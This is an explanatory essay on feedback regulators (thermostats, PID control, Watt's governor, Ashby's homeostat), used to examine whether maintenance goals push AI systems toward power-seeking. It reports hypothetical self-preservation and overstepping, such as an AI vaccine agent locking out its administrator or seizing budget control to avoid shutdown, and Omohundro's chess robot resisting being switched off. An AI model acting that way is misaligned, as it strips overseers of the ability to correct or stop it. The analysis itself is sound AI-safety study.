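# Thermostats, homeostats and feedback regulators: maintenance without dangerous agency

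## What a maintenance goal is and why it is thought dangerous

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches a heater on and off to keep that temperature near a chosen value. It is the most familiar kind of feedback regulator, a device or program that senses a condition and acts to keep it within limits. Other examples are the float valve in a toilet cistern and the cruise control in a car. Engineers call the value a regulator is meant to hold, such as 20 °C, its set point. Feedback regulators have run unattended in homes and factories for generations. They matter to the debate about artificial intelligence because a thermostat has a job with no end and does it without becoming a threat to anyone.

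An endless task is one of the stock reasons for fearing an artificial agent. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a machine whose only purpose is to calculate the decimals of pi indefinitely. He argues that such a machine would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes it as a common concern that many objectives give an AI system an incentive to preserve itself. Keeping a living room at 20 °C is also an endless task, and a thermostat can't do it once someone has unscrewed it from the wall. So either endlessness matters less to the argument than it appears to, or the argument depends on something the thermostat lacks.

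### Goals that end and goals that do not

Designers of software agents distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes an achievement goal as one that an agent adopts to reach a particular state and drops on reaching it. With a maintenance goal, the agent tries to keep a state true indefinitely and to restore it after each lapse. The paper's example is a Mars rover, for which running an experiment on a rock is an achievement goal and always having enough battery charge to return to base is a maintenance goal.

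Getting to the airport and getting a load of washing clean are achievement goals, while keeping a bedroom between 18 and 20 °C and never running out of milk are maintenance goals. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, applies the same distinction to machines. A driverless car has the achievement goal of reaching its destination, and a thermostat has the maintenance goal of keeping the temperature within an acceptable range.

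Harland and colleagues write a maintenance goal as maintain(*k*, *m*, *S*, *F*), which means that once *k* is true, the system should keep *m* true until *S* or *F* becomes true. For a greenhouse heater, *k* might be "the frost season has begun", *m* "the air stays above 5 °C", *S* "the seedlings have gone outdoors" and *F* "the heater is beyond repair". *S* stands for success by convention, but it marks the moment when the goal stops being relevant, and keeping *m* true does not bring that moment about. This is the main difference from an achievement goal. Keeping the greenhouse at 8 °C for a night, or even a whole winter, brings the heater's job no closer to completion. Often nobody specifies an *S* at all.

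Each lapse creates a small, finite task of restoring *m*, and some agents take on this task as soon as they foresee a lapse. In practice, maintenance is therefore an open-ended series of small achievement goals.

The definition doesn't specify what kind of system has the goal. A hospital that needs to keep its vaccines between 2 and 8 °C can give the same maintenance goal to the refrigerator's thermostat, a night porter with a thermometer, or an AI agent with access to the hospital's computers and purchasing accounts.

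### Agents, power and instrumental convergence

The word "agent" has a broad sense and a narrower one. In the broad sense, which Molina reports, an agent is anything that can observe its environment and act to achieve its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the narrower sense, in which an agent is, very roughly, an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. People who worry about AI agents usually have the narrower sense in mind, though they do not always say so.

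An agent of that kind plans, meaning it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the state it is after. To plan, it needs a world model. Molina notes that AI researchers use this term both for a record of the current surroundings and for a means of predicting how they would change if the system took a given action. From here on, "world model" has the second sense, which is the one that matters for the argument. Lookahead means using such predictions over several steps before choosing an action.

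In this literature, power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, whether through resources, access or freedom from interference. It need not be political. A program gains power when it obtains an administrator's password or copies itself to a machine its owners cannot reach. Tarsney also counts staying in existence as a form of power, because a dead agent has none.

The thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in 2008), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves from harm, protecting their goals from modification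 and acquiring resources. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot built to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any course of action that allows the shutdown scores very low by the robot's own goal. Omohundro concludes that the robot will act strongly to prevent the shutdown, even though no one programmed it to fear death.

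Bostrom took up the idea and named it instrumental convergence. He argues that certain intermediate aims would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so serves nearly everything else they want. He developed the thesis at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Since then, several researchers have tried to prove versions of it for idealised agents, and critics dispute how much the proofs establish.

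One of Bostrom's cases comes very close to upkeep. He imagines a superintelligence, a system whose reasoning far exceeds any human's, that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet, but with no time limit. Bostrom thinks such a system would still reach into the rest of the universe. It could use resources from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways of running the protected region, and to surround the region with ever stronger defences. If its technology were good enough that each further gain took few resources, he argues, the process might continue indefinitely, even though each new layer of defence added less than the one before.

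### The argument in steps

Applied to a maintenance goal, the reasoning of Omohundro and Bostrom runs as follows.

1. The condition must hold at all future times.
2. Many events could make it fail, and one of them is that someone switches off the system that maintains it.
3. Preventing those events makes the condition last longer.
4. Power helps to prevent them.
5. So the system will seek power, and will resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

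An AI agent in charge of the vaccines has to keep them cold tonight and every night after. They could warm because of a power cut, a broken compressor, a careless cleaner, a budget cut, or an administrator who shuts down the agent and forgets to replace it. The agent could prepare for a power cut by installing a backup generator, prevent a budget cut by taking control of the budget, and prevent a shutdown by locking the administrator out of the system. The last two would be dangerous agency, that is, choosing actions that block correction or take control the agent was not given, because they serve its goal.

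The first premise matters because small risks accumulate over a task with no end. If shutdown is the only threat, and each year carries an independent 1 percent chance of it, the system has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of maintaining the condition for a century. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.1 percent raises that chance to about 90 percent. For a job that takes one day, the same reduction improves the system's chance of finishing by less than three thousandths of a percentage point, which would hardly justify the effort of locking anyone out.

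The arithmetic also explains why the third premise refers to the condition lasting longer rather than for ever. Under any constant yearly risk, however small, the probability of lasting for ever is zero. The expected time to failure, however, rises as the risk falls. It is one divided by the yearly risk, which gives a hundred years in the first case and a thousand in the second. Cutting the remaining risk to a tenth always makes the expected duration ten times longer, so there is always something left to gain.

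### Where the system comes in

The first premise describes the goal. The next three describe the world in relation to the goal, and whether they are true doesn't depend on who has the job. A power cut warms the vaccines just as much whether a porter or a superintelligence is looking after them, and a generator helps in either case. Only the conclusion is about what a system will do, and it doesn't follow without several assumptions that are not among the four premises.

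The system must have a threat model, a set of events that it represents as able to make its condition fail, and this set must include shutdown. It must be able to predict that some action now would make a later shutdown less likely, which requires a world model and lookahead. That action must be in its action space, the set of everything it can do, which can range from two switch positions to any command on a computer. The system must also choose actions by their likely effect on the goal. Finally, no other consideration, whether another goal or a drawback of the action, can outweigh the gain.

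Even the first premise is ambiguous. "The condition must hold at all future times" can state what the owner wants or describe something the system itself computes with. The argument requires the second reading, but a person who says that a machine "has a maintenance goal" may have established only the first.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the same step in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. Bostrom claims that certain things would help with a wide range of goals (Thorstad labels this Goal Realization), "implying" that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad replies that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values that count against it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) covers the special case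 of shutdown, where the usual argument is that agents are likely to avoid shutdown because self-preservation is useful. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that continued operation could become useful to a system that does not have it as a final goal, but that whether this happens depends on the system and its operating constraints.

### A strong version and a loose one

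The worry is strongest when its proponents state these assumptions explicitly and restrict it to capable planners. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI systems that seek power, did this in a 2025 essay. On his account, an AI system's behaviour must come from making and comparing plans, and the system must be coherent enough to carry out the plan it picks. The plans it considers must include ways of gaining power that nobody intended, which requires a model of the world good enough to show where power lies and what it is useful for. The system must also care about consequences over a long enough period to gain the power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it does not have the time. Finally, seeking power must be worthwhile by the system's own standards, given the odds of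 failure, any aversion to the steps involved and how satisfactory the well-behaved alternative is.

If such a system really plans around a maintenance goal, that goal alone gives it a long period to optimise over. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI systems that optimise over unbounded periods, but he thinks designers could produce one by accident. For example, they might train a system to be harmless and end up with one that tries to minimise harm into the distant future. Maintenance goals look like another way to produce such a system by accident, since people often assign open-ended jobs such as keeping a website running or a stockroom full.

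On the strong version, Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if a goal requires a system to operate over some span of time, shutting the system down early sets the goal back by definition, so there is no need to survey possible goals to show it. But Clark also holds that two agents with the same goal can pose very different risks if only one of them is competent at modelling its surroundings, including the people who control it. Even when a system's goal makes shutdown a loss, the system may be unable to register that loss.

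The loose version drops all of this and treats the goal alone as enough. Something close to it appears in Omohundro's short post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The sentence is that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none once someone has turned you off, then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. Omohundro adds that the drives apply to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including biological minds, companies, insect hives and bacteria. He exempts a few "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off. He was more careful in an earlier talk, where he spoke of systems that had become "sufficiently powerful" and had at least some ability to model the future effects of their actions. Someone who read only the later post could reasonably conclude that the goal is enough.

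Applied to maintenance goals, the loose version is that any system with such a goal will seek power and resist shutdown simply because it has that goal. A single clear exception would refute this, and the thermostat may be one. The thermostat is not a counterexample to the strong version, which concerns only systems that plan.

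## How a thermostat holds a temperature

A thermostat works in a loop with the heater and the room. In an older household model, the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. According to UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip*, when the house has cooled far enough below the set point, the strip touches a contact or tips a mercury switch. This closes an electrical circuit and starts the furnace. The furnace heats the room, which warms the strip, and once the air is back at the set point, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. The room then cools and the cycle repeats.

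The strip senses the temperature, compares it with the set point and works the switch. The comparison is mechanical. Turning the dial moves the strip relative to the contact, so the device represents a setting of 20 °C as a distance between two pieces of metal. An electronic thermostat compares two numbers instead, but the feedback loop is otherwise the same.

Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback because the device pushes the temperature in the opposite direction to the error, turning the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, so that warmth turned the heater on, every rise in temperature would lead to a further rise.

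### Why there are two thresholds

If the heater switched on just below 20 °C and off just above it, it would flick on and off as fast as the sensor could respond. On-off controllers therefore switch on at a lower limit and off at an upper one. Pout (2017), in *Evidence Gathering*, a report on heating controls for the British government, explains that without the gap between these limits, constant cycling would wear out the heating system. The gap makes the room temperature swing, typically by around 3 °C with a mechanical thermostat and 1 to 1.5 °C with an electronic one.

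Between the two limits, the heater stays in whatever state it was last in. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a rule whose output depends partly on its own previous value. The device therefore has one bit of memory, which records whether the heater was last switched on or off. The position of the switch is enough to store it.

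### One room, worked through

Suppose a room obeys the equation

dT/dt = (T_out − T)/10 + 3u

where T is the room temperature, T_out is the temperature outside, time is in hours, and u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The first term is the heat loss. For every degree by which the room is warmer than the air outside, it cools by a tenth of a degree per hour. The second term is the heater, which on its own would warm the room by 3 °C an hour. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give an equation of this form, with extra terms for sunshine and for heat from people and appliances, as the simplest useful model of a heated zone. The thermostat has a set point of 20 °C, and it switches the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C.

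When it is 5 °C outside, a room at about 20 °C loses 1.5 °C an hour with the heater off. With the heater on it gains 3 and loses 1.5, so it warms by 1.5 °C an hour. The gap between the thresholds is 1 °C wide, so the room takes about 40 minutes to cross it in either direction. (The exact solution, 10 ln(15.5/14.5) hours, also comes to 40 minutes.) The heater runs for 40 minutes and rests for 40. Other weather gives other rhythms:

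| Outside | Heater runs for | Heater rests for | Share of time on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 min | 60 min | one third |
| 5 °C | 40 min | 40 min | one half |
| 0 °C | 60 min | 30 min | two thirds |
| −5 °C | 120 min | 24 min | five sixths |

These shares are almost exactly the (20 − T_out)/30 needed to keep the room at 20 °C on average. The thermostat produces them without measuring the outdoor temperature or calculating a share, because in colder weather the room cools through the gap faster and warms back up more slowly.

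A timer that ran the heater half the time would do just as well as a thermostat on a 5 °C day. On a freezing day it would let the room average 15 °C, and on a 10 °C day it would heat it to 25 °C. Control that doesn't measure its result is called open-loop control. Pout describes basic weather-compensation controls that work this way, setting the heat from the outdoor temperature alone, and an installer has to tune them to the building. Feedback needs much less tuning because it corrects for an open window or a crowd of guests even if nobody planned for them.

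The loop holds the temperature steady only at the sensor. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, describes how one of its authors had new ovens installed against the other side of the wall that held the thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, heat from the ovens keeps the thermostat from turning on the furnace, and his study gets cold.

Real rooms also respond late. Radiators stay hot after the boiler has stopped, so the temperature overshoots. In a simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, with a delay of three minutes and a gap of 1 °C, the room's temperature swung by about 1.7 °C. Some older thermostats reduce the overshoot with a part called an anticipator. UCSB Physics describes it as a short wire that gently heats the strip while the furnace is running, so that the furnace stops a little early. An engineer anticipated the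 overshoot and added the wire, which doesn't predict anything itself and warms whenever current flows through it.

### Cold nights, changed settings and power cuts

At −15 °C outside, the heater can't keep up. With the heater on (u = 1), heating balances heat loss when the room is at 15 °C, since (−15 − 15)/10 + 3 = 0. If the room starts at 20 °C with the heater already on, it drops below 19.5 °C after about an hour, reaches 16.8 °C after ten hours and then slowly approaches 15 °C. The thermostat keeps the switch closed throughout, but it has no other way to warm the room and can't alert anyone.

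To prevent this failure, the designer must choose a furnace that produces, in the words of the Pearson chapter, "more heat than the house loses on the worst day". In this room, heating reaches its limit at about −10 °C outside. Below −9.5 °C the heater never switches off, and below −10.5 °C even continuous heating can't hold the room at 19.5 °C.

If it is 5 °C outside, the room is at 20 °C, and the owner turns the dial down to 18 °C, the thresholds move to 17.5 and 18.5 °C. The heater stays off for about an hour and fifty minutes while the room cools, then resumes its usual cycle around 18 °C. Omohundro's list of drives includes protecting one's goals from modification, but a thermostat does nothing to protect its set point. Anyone can turn the dial, and the old value then no longer affects the heater.

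If the power fails at the same outdoor temperature, the heater stops and the room drifts towards 5 °C, reaching about 10.5 °C after ten hours. When the power returns, the reading is below the lower threshold, so the heater runs and brings the room back to 19.5 °C in roughly four and a half hours. The thermostat keeps no record of the power cut and does not prepare for the next one. The same would happen if the owner switched the system off for ten hours.

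### Proportional control

An on-off thermostat gives full heat or none. A proportional controller instead varies the heat with the size of the error, meaning the set point minus the reading. For the same room, let

u = 0.5(20 − T), limited to values between 0 and 1.

The heater now gives full output at 18 °C or below, half output at 19 °C and nothing at 20 °C or above. A boiler that can only be on or off can deliver a fraction of its output by running part of the time. In Pout's example, a controller delivers 40 percent by running the boiler for four minutes out of every ten.

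The swing disappears, but the room settles at the wrong temperature. When it is 5 °C outside, holding 20 °C takes half the heater's output, and at 20 °C the rule gives no output at all. The room therefore cools until the error is large enough to produce the heat it needs. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

(5 − T)/10 + 1.5(20 − T) = 0, so T = 19.06 °C,

with the heater at about 47 percent. On a freezing day the room settles lower still, at 18.75 °C.

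A stronger response shrinks this offset. If the factor of 0.5 (the gain) becomes 5, the room settles at 19.90 °C. The equation for this room has no delays, so it would stay stable at any gain. In a real system, a controller with a very high gain reacts so strongly to a late reading that it overshoots the target. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) work through a system that responds with a lag. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave it 50, 33 and 17 percent short of the target, with more oscillation each time, and at a gain of 8 it becomes unstable.

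A proportional controller needs no memory, since its output depends only on the current reading.

### Integral control

The remaining error goes away if the controller also takes past errors into account. Let S be the running total of the error over time, measured in degree-hours, so that an hour spent 1 °C too cold adds one and an hour spent 1 °C too warm subtracts one. The rule becomes

u = 0.5(20 − T) + 0.2S, again limited to values between 0 and 1.

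While the room is below 20 °C, S keeps growing and increases the heat. The room can no longer settle at 19.06 °C, because S would still be rising there. When it is 5 °C outside, S settles at 2.5, which supplies the half output needed (0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5) with the room at 20 °C.

If S starts at zero with the room at 19.06 °C, the error after t hours is

2.34e^(−0.6t) − 1.41e^(−t),

which is about 0.8 °C after one hour and 0.1 °C after five.

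Åström and Murray prove the general result, which some engineers call "the magic of integral action". If a system with integral control reaches a steady state, the error there must be zero, because any other error would still be changing the total. The proof requires that a steady state exists, but it requires no knowledge of the room or the heater. When it is −15 °C outside, the room stays at 15 °C as before, while the total keeps growing without warming the room further. This fault is known as integral windup.

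Integral control requires storing one number, a running total. A computer can keep it in memory, but Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that in a widely used digital version, the controller calculates only changes in output, and the valve's position stores the total.

Many controllers can add a third term, the derivative, which responds to how fast the error is changing. It in effect extends the current trend in a straight line a short way into the future. Together the three terms make up PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand regulating controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97 percent used some form of PID. The derivative term is often left out. Åström and Murray also cite a survey of controllers for more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in the Chinese province of Guangdong, in which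 94.4 percent used only the proportional and integral terms and so made no prediction of the future. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that heating systems in the field normally omit the derivative too, because buildings respond too slowly for it to help much.

### Watt's governor and Maxwell's condition

People built feedback regulators long before there was a theory of them. Around 1620 the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel built an incubator for hens' eggs in which expanding alcohol lowered a damper over the furnace flue as the temperature rose. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, calls this regulator the first independent European feedback system and notes that it had screws for changing the set point.

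The most famous early regulator is the centrifugal governor that James Watt's firm fitted to its steam engines from the late 1780s. According to Bissell, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton had seen a similar device controlling the millstones at the Albion Mill in London. Two weighted balls spin on arms around a shaft that the engine drives. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and move levers that open the steam valve wider. The extra steam restores most of the lost speed.

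The governor doesn't restore all of the lost speed, because the valve stays wider open only while the balls hang lower, and they hang lower only when the engine turns more slowly. This is proportional control, and the remaining loss of speed is the same kind of error as the room's 0.94 °C shortfall. England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides.

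That year the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first general theory of them. His reason was practical, because an experiment to determine the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, needed a coil that spun at a constant speed, and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor for it. In *On Governors*, Maxwell used the word "moderators" for devices like Watt's, in which more driving power always leaves the machine running slightly faster. He reserved "governors" for devices that bring the speed back to its normal value. In a true governor, the spinning part acts on the machine through a separate piece, which keeps increasing the resistance for as long as the machine runs too fast and reduces it when the machine runs too slow. The position of that piece represents the running total of past errors, which makes the device a mechanical form of integral control.

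Maxwell also asked when such a machine would settle down after a disturbance. He wrote that the motion then consists of the steady running plus several components, each of which can grow steadily, shrink steadily, or swing back and forth more and more widely or less and less widely. The machine is stable only if every component dies away. Mathematically, each component corresponds to a root of a certain equation, and every root must have a negative real part. The room under integral control meets this condition because its error has two components, with exponents of −0.6 and −1, and both die away.

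Maxwell observed that inventors had tended to overlook the swinging components of a machine's motion because they naturally attended to what the machine was designed to do. Adjusting Jenkin's governor could make it regulate faster and faster, until it broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. Maxwell could state the full condition for stability in terms of the machine's measurements only for simpler cases, and he hoped mathematicians would take up the rest. Edward Routh found the general test in the 1870s, and Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent one independently in the 1890s.

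### What a thermostat lacks

An on-off thermostat uses one temperature reading, two thresholds and the last position of a switch. Integral control adds a running total of past temperature errors. These devices can keep a room comfortable for decades, yet they lack most of what the argument about dangerous agents assumes.

The on-off, proportional and integral rules that thermostats use make no predictions, because none of them has a term for a later temperature. The Pearson chapter compares simple feedback to driving in thick fog, when the driver can see only the road immediately in front of the car. A derivative term extends a single trend slightly into the future, but it doesn't calculate what would happen if the heater did something else.

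A simple thermostat produces one output from each reading and whatever it has stored. It has no alternative plans to compare and no score for ranking them. Model predictive control, a more advanced method, chooses among possible sequences of actions by their predicted results.

A thermostat's heating rule has no variable that represents the thermostat, its off switch, its power supply or the person who might disconnect it. Some electronic models check their batteries and display a warning for the owner, but this doesn't change how they control the heat. An open window, a broken boiler and a boiler that someone has deliberately shut down can all produce the same drop in temperature, and the thermostat responds to all three by closing the same switch. After a whole day at −15 °C, with the room far below its set point, an on-off thermostat is in the same state as it is during an ordinary forty-minute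 run of the heater.

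## Ashby's homeostat and the limits of simple regulation

A thermostat wired backwards cannot correct the mistake. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, which he called the homeostat, that could recover from this kind of fault. It finds its own way of holding a condition, even after changes nobody planned for. Like the thermostat, it has no world model and no lookahead.

*The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) traces the homeostat to a notebook entry of November 1946 and describes a bulky apparatus that Ashby built from military surplus parts. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) dates its completion to March 1948. Ashby wanted to explain how a brain, if it is only a mechanism, can learn to behave in ways that suit its surroundings. The standard example in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may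 walk almost into the flames, spit at them or stalk them, but it ends up sitting where it is warm and doesn't get burnt. Ashby asked what sort of mechanism could improve like this without having the better behaviour built in.

### Four needles and four switches

The homeostat has four identical units. Each has a pivoted magnet with a wire that dips into a trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough create a voltage that varies along its length, so the voltage the wire picks up depends on where the magnet is pointing. The unit converts this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. The current flows through coils in all four units, including the one that produced it, and the coils push the magnets one way or the other. Each magnet therefore moves under the influence of all four units, and its movement changes the currents that drive the others.

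In a simplified form that leaves out inertia, the machine obeys

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄

for each unit i from 1 to 4. Here xᵢ is the deflection of needle i, and aᵢₖ gives the strength and direction of unit k's effect on unit i. There are sixteen of these numbers. With some sets of values all four needles return to the centre after a push, and with others they swing out to their limits. The test is the one Maxwell found for governors, that every component of the motion must die away.

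Ashby could set the sixteen numbers by hand, which made the homeostat an ordinary regulator that someone had adjusted well or badly. He could also let four uniselectors set them. These are stepping switches like those in old telephone exchanges. Each has 25 positions, and each position puts different electrical components in the path of the currents entering its unit. Ashby took the component values from a published table of random numbers, so he didn't choose any position because he knew it would work. When a needle swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes, and the unit's uniselector advances one position every two or three seconds until the needle comes back.

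Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Trying them all at two to three seconds each would take between nine and fourteen days. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives 781,250 for the same part of the machine, because he also counts whether the relay is open or closed.

### A run with a reversed connection

In the simplest run that Ashby recorded, a single unit fed its output back into itself through its uniselector. The equation then shrinks to

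dx/dt = s·a·x

where a is the value at the current switch position and s is +1 or −1, depending on which way round the connection is. If s·a is negative, the current pushes the needle back to the centre. If it is positive, any small deflection grows.

At the start, the value set by the uniselector suited the connection, so the magnet returned when Ashby pushed it aside. He then reversed the connection, and the current drove the needle outwards until it passed its limit and the uniselector stepped. The first new value happened to bring the needle back. After Ashby reversed the connection again, the needle passed its limit under three switch positions in a row. The fourth brought it back to the centre, and the uniselector stopped. When Ashby pushed the magnet once more, it returned as it had at the start.

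In a test with two units, Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand. The uniselector, which controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, then came to rest at a position that reversed that effect too, cancelling the first reversal.

Ashby also tested the machine with a complication he thought of only after building it. While three units were running, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable. The switches stepped, and the needles settled under new values. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new values worked only with the fibre in place.

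### Essential variables, step-functions and ultrastability

An essential variable is a quantity that must stay within limits for a system to survive. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, gives body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples. The positions of the homeostat's needles represent such quantities.

A step-function is a quantity that stays constant for a time and then jumps, as the resistance of a fuse does when the fuse blows. The component values on the homeostat's uniselectors are step-functions. The conditions that make a step-function jump are called its critical states. In the homeostat, these are needle deflections of about 45°.

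Ashby called a system ultrastable if its step-functions jump when it reaches a critical state, and if it has so many step-functions that the supply of new arrangements is practically endless. Such a system discards every arrangement that leads it to a critical state and keeps the first one that doesn't. A later edition of the book, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, describes two feedback loops. The first runs continuously between the system and its surroundings and corrects ordinary disturbances. The second, which a thermostat lacks, works intermittently and much more slowly, and changes how the system reacts.

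Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons, the surfaces that roll an aeroplane, have been reversed. After a small disturbance, the automatic pilot would increase the roll and keep increasing it to the very end. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll reached the limit, the homeostat would change its own connections until a new arrangement brought the plane level.

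### Why the homeostat is a harder case than the thermostat

The homeostat is harder to dismiss than the thermostat as a counterexample to the claim that maintenance leads to dangerous agency. The thermostat's designer solved its problem in advance, knowing that heaters warm rooms and wiring the switch accordingly. Ashby estimated that a designer who wanted to stabilise an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables would have to set at least a thousand numbers correctly, but would have to specify only about six things for an ultrastable system of the same size. Such a system can settle into an arrangement that nobody chose or foresaw.

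Nothing in the homeostat represents what the next switch position will do, so its search for a stable arrangement is blind. When the relay closes, the switch moves on, and the needle's movement then determines whether the switch moves again. The homeostat also can't compare two arrangements that both work, because the relay stays open whether the needle returns at once or returns slowly while staying inside its limits. The homeostat stops at the first arrangement that holds, whereas Bostrom's imagined superintelligence goes on adding layers of defence around its region of space.

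Repeated knocks can improve on that first arrangement. If an arrangement lets the needles rest close to their limits, a small push is enough to close the relay and restart the search, but an arrangement that keeps them near the centre survives the same push. Ashby argued that an ultrastable system therefore tends to end up with sturdier arrangements after a long period of small random disturbances. The system doesn't have to measure sturdiness for this to happen.

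The same process can reduce the effect of someone who keeps interfering. In one experiment, Ashby connected two units so that the first drove the second, then repeatedly pushed the first needle. Whenever a push sent the second needle past its limit, the second unit's uniselector stepped to a new position. It settled at one that passed on too little of the push to move the second needle past its limit, so Ashby's later pushes had less effect. If the pushes had been attempts to correct the machine, it would have become harder to correct. This isn't dangerous agency as defined earlier, since no part of the homeostat represented Ashby or chose an action because it would keep him out. But it does suggest that the safety of a blind search depends on which actions are available to it. If one of the switch positions had cut a wire that the operator needed, and the needles had stayed central, the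 homeostat would have kept that position.

Switching the machine off creates no such pressure. The uniselectors can't step without power, so a shutdown never makes the machine replace an arrangement that allowed it.

### The cost of bad trials

A homeostat can detect a bad arrangement only by trying it. In an aeroplane, each bad arrangement would increase the roll until the trial ended. In a vaccine refrigerator, a trial that reversed the cooling would warm the vaccines. A planner with an accurate world model could reject both arrangements without trying them.

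Ashby acknowledged that the homeostat's trial-and-error method can fail. He gave the example of a state that releases a powerful spring, which drags the magnets away from the centre. If the machine drifted towards that state, it would do nothing to avoid it, because nothing goes wrong until the spring is released. Trial and error works when damage builds up gradually enough to leave time for another attempt.

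The limits also have to be in the right place. Di Paolo objects to the idea of an essential variable because it is hard to see how a variable is essential if it can leave its bounds without causing death. A designer can avoid this problem by starting the search early. If vaccines spoil above 8 °C, the switches should begin to step at 7 °C. Living things can lack such a warning. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove.

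Each trial also has to last long enough for a good arrangement to bring the needle back before the switch moves on, but if it lasts too long, a bad arrangement does more damage. Two or three seconds suited the homeostat's needles. A room warms and cools much more slowly than a needle swings, so trials with a heater would have to be far longer.

The homeostat doesn't store past solutions. If it adapts to one set of conditions, then to a second, and the first set returns, it has to adapt all over again.

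### How long a blind search takes

The search can also take a long time. Suppose N parts of a system must all be right at once, and in each trial every part independently has an even chance of being right. A trial then succeeds with probability (1/2)ᴺ, so the search takes 2ᴺ trials on average.

| Parts that must be right together | Average number of trials | Average time at 3 seconds a trial |
|---|---|---|
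| 1 | 2 | 6 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | 48 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 51 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 36 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 102 years |

In Ashby's example, with a thousand parts and one trial a second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries.

The wait is so long because a part that is right doesn't stay right while the others are still wrong. If each part could settle permanently before the next one began, the thousand parts would take an average of two seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total. (Ashby printed eight minutes, which doesn't match his formula.) If all thousand searched at the same time without disturbing one another, the last would usually settle after about eleven seconds.

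Requiring one arrangement to suit many environments has a similar effect. Ashby supposed that an arrangement has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that finding one for a single environment takes a second on average. Finding one that suits three environments would then take about a minute and a half, and one that suits twenty would take more than three billion centuries. He concluded that a brain can't work as one enormous homeostat, and devoted the rest of the book to systems whose parts affect one another only some of the time.

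### A homeostat on wheels

Ashby thought that the ACE, a digital computer designed by Alan Turing, could imitate the homeostat, according to the Archives Hub catalogue entry for one of his letters to Turing. He also speculated about a homeostat that moved around and sought out bright light. Battle has combined the two ideas in a program that solves the homeostat's equations and drives a robot.

In Battle's simulations, two units were enough to keep a robot within range of a single lamp. This still worked after he removed every direct connection between the units, because each could affect the other by moving the robot, which changed the input to its light sensors.

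Battle then built a physical version. It had two motors, one for each side, and four light sensors around its body. The essential variables were the light level and the motor outputs, which had limits to keep the motors from getting stuck at full speed. Every three seconds the program checked these variables, and if one was out of bounds it chose new connection strengths at random. Battle counted an arrangement as stable if it survived for twenty checks, or one minute.

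The robot found many stable arrangements, and in many of them it spun on the spot. Battle notes that staying still is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. In a more interesting arrangement, the robot drove backwards in a circle around the lamp, completing a lap about every 6.7 seconds. The light stayed above the minimum throughout the half minute of readings that Battle plots.

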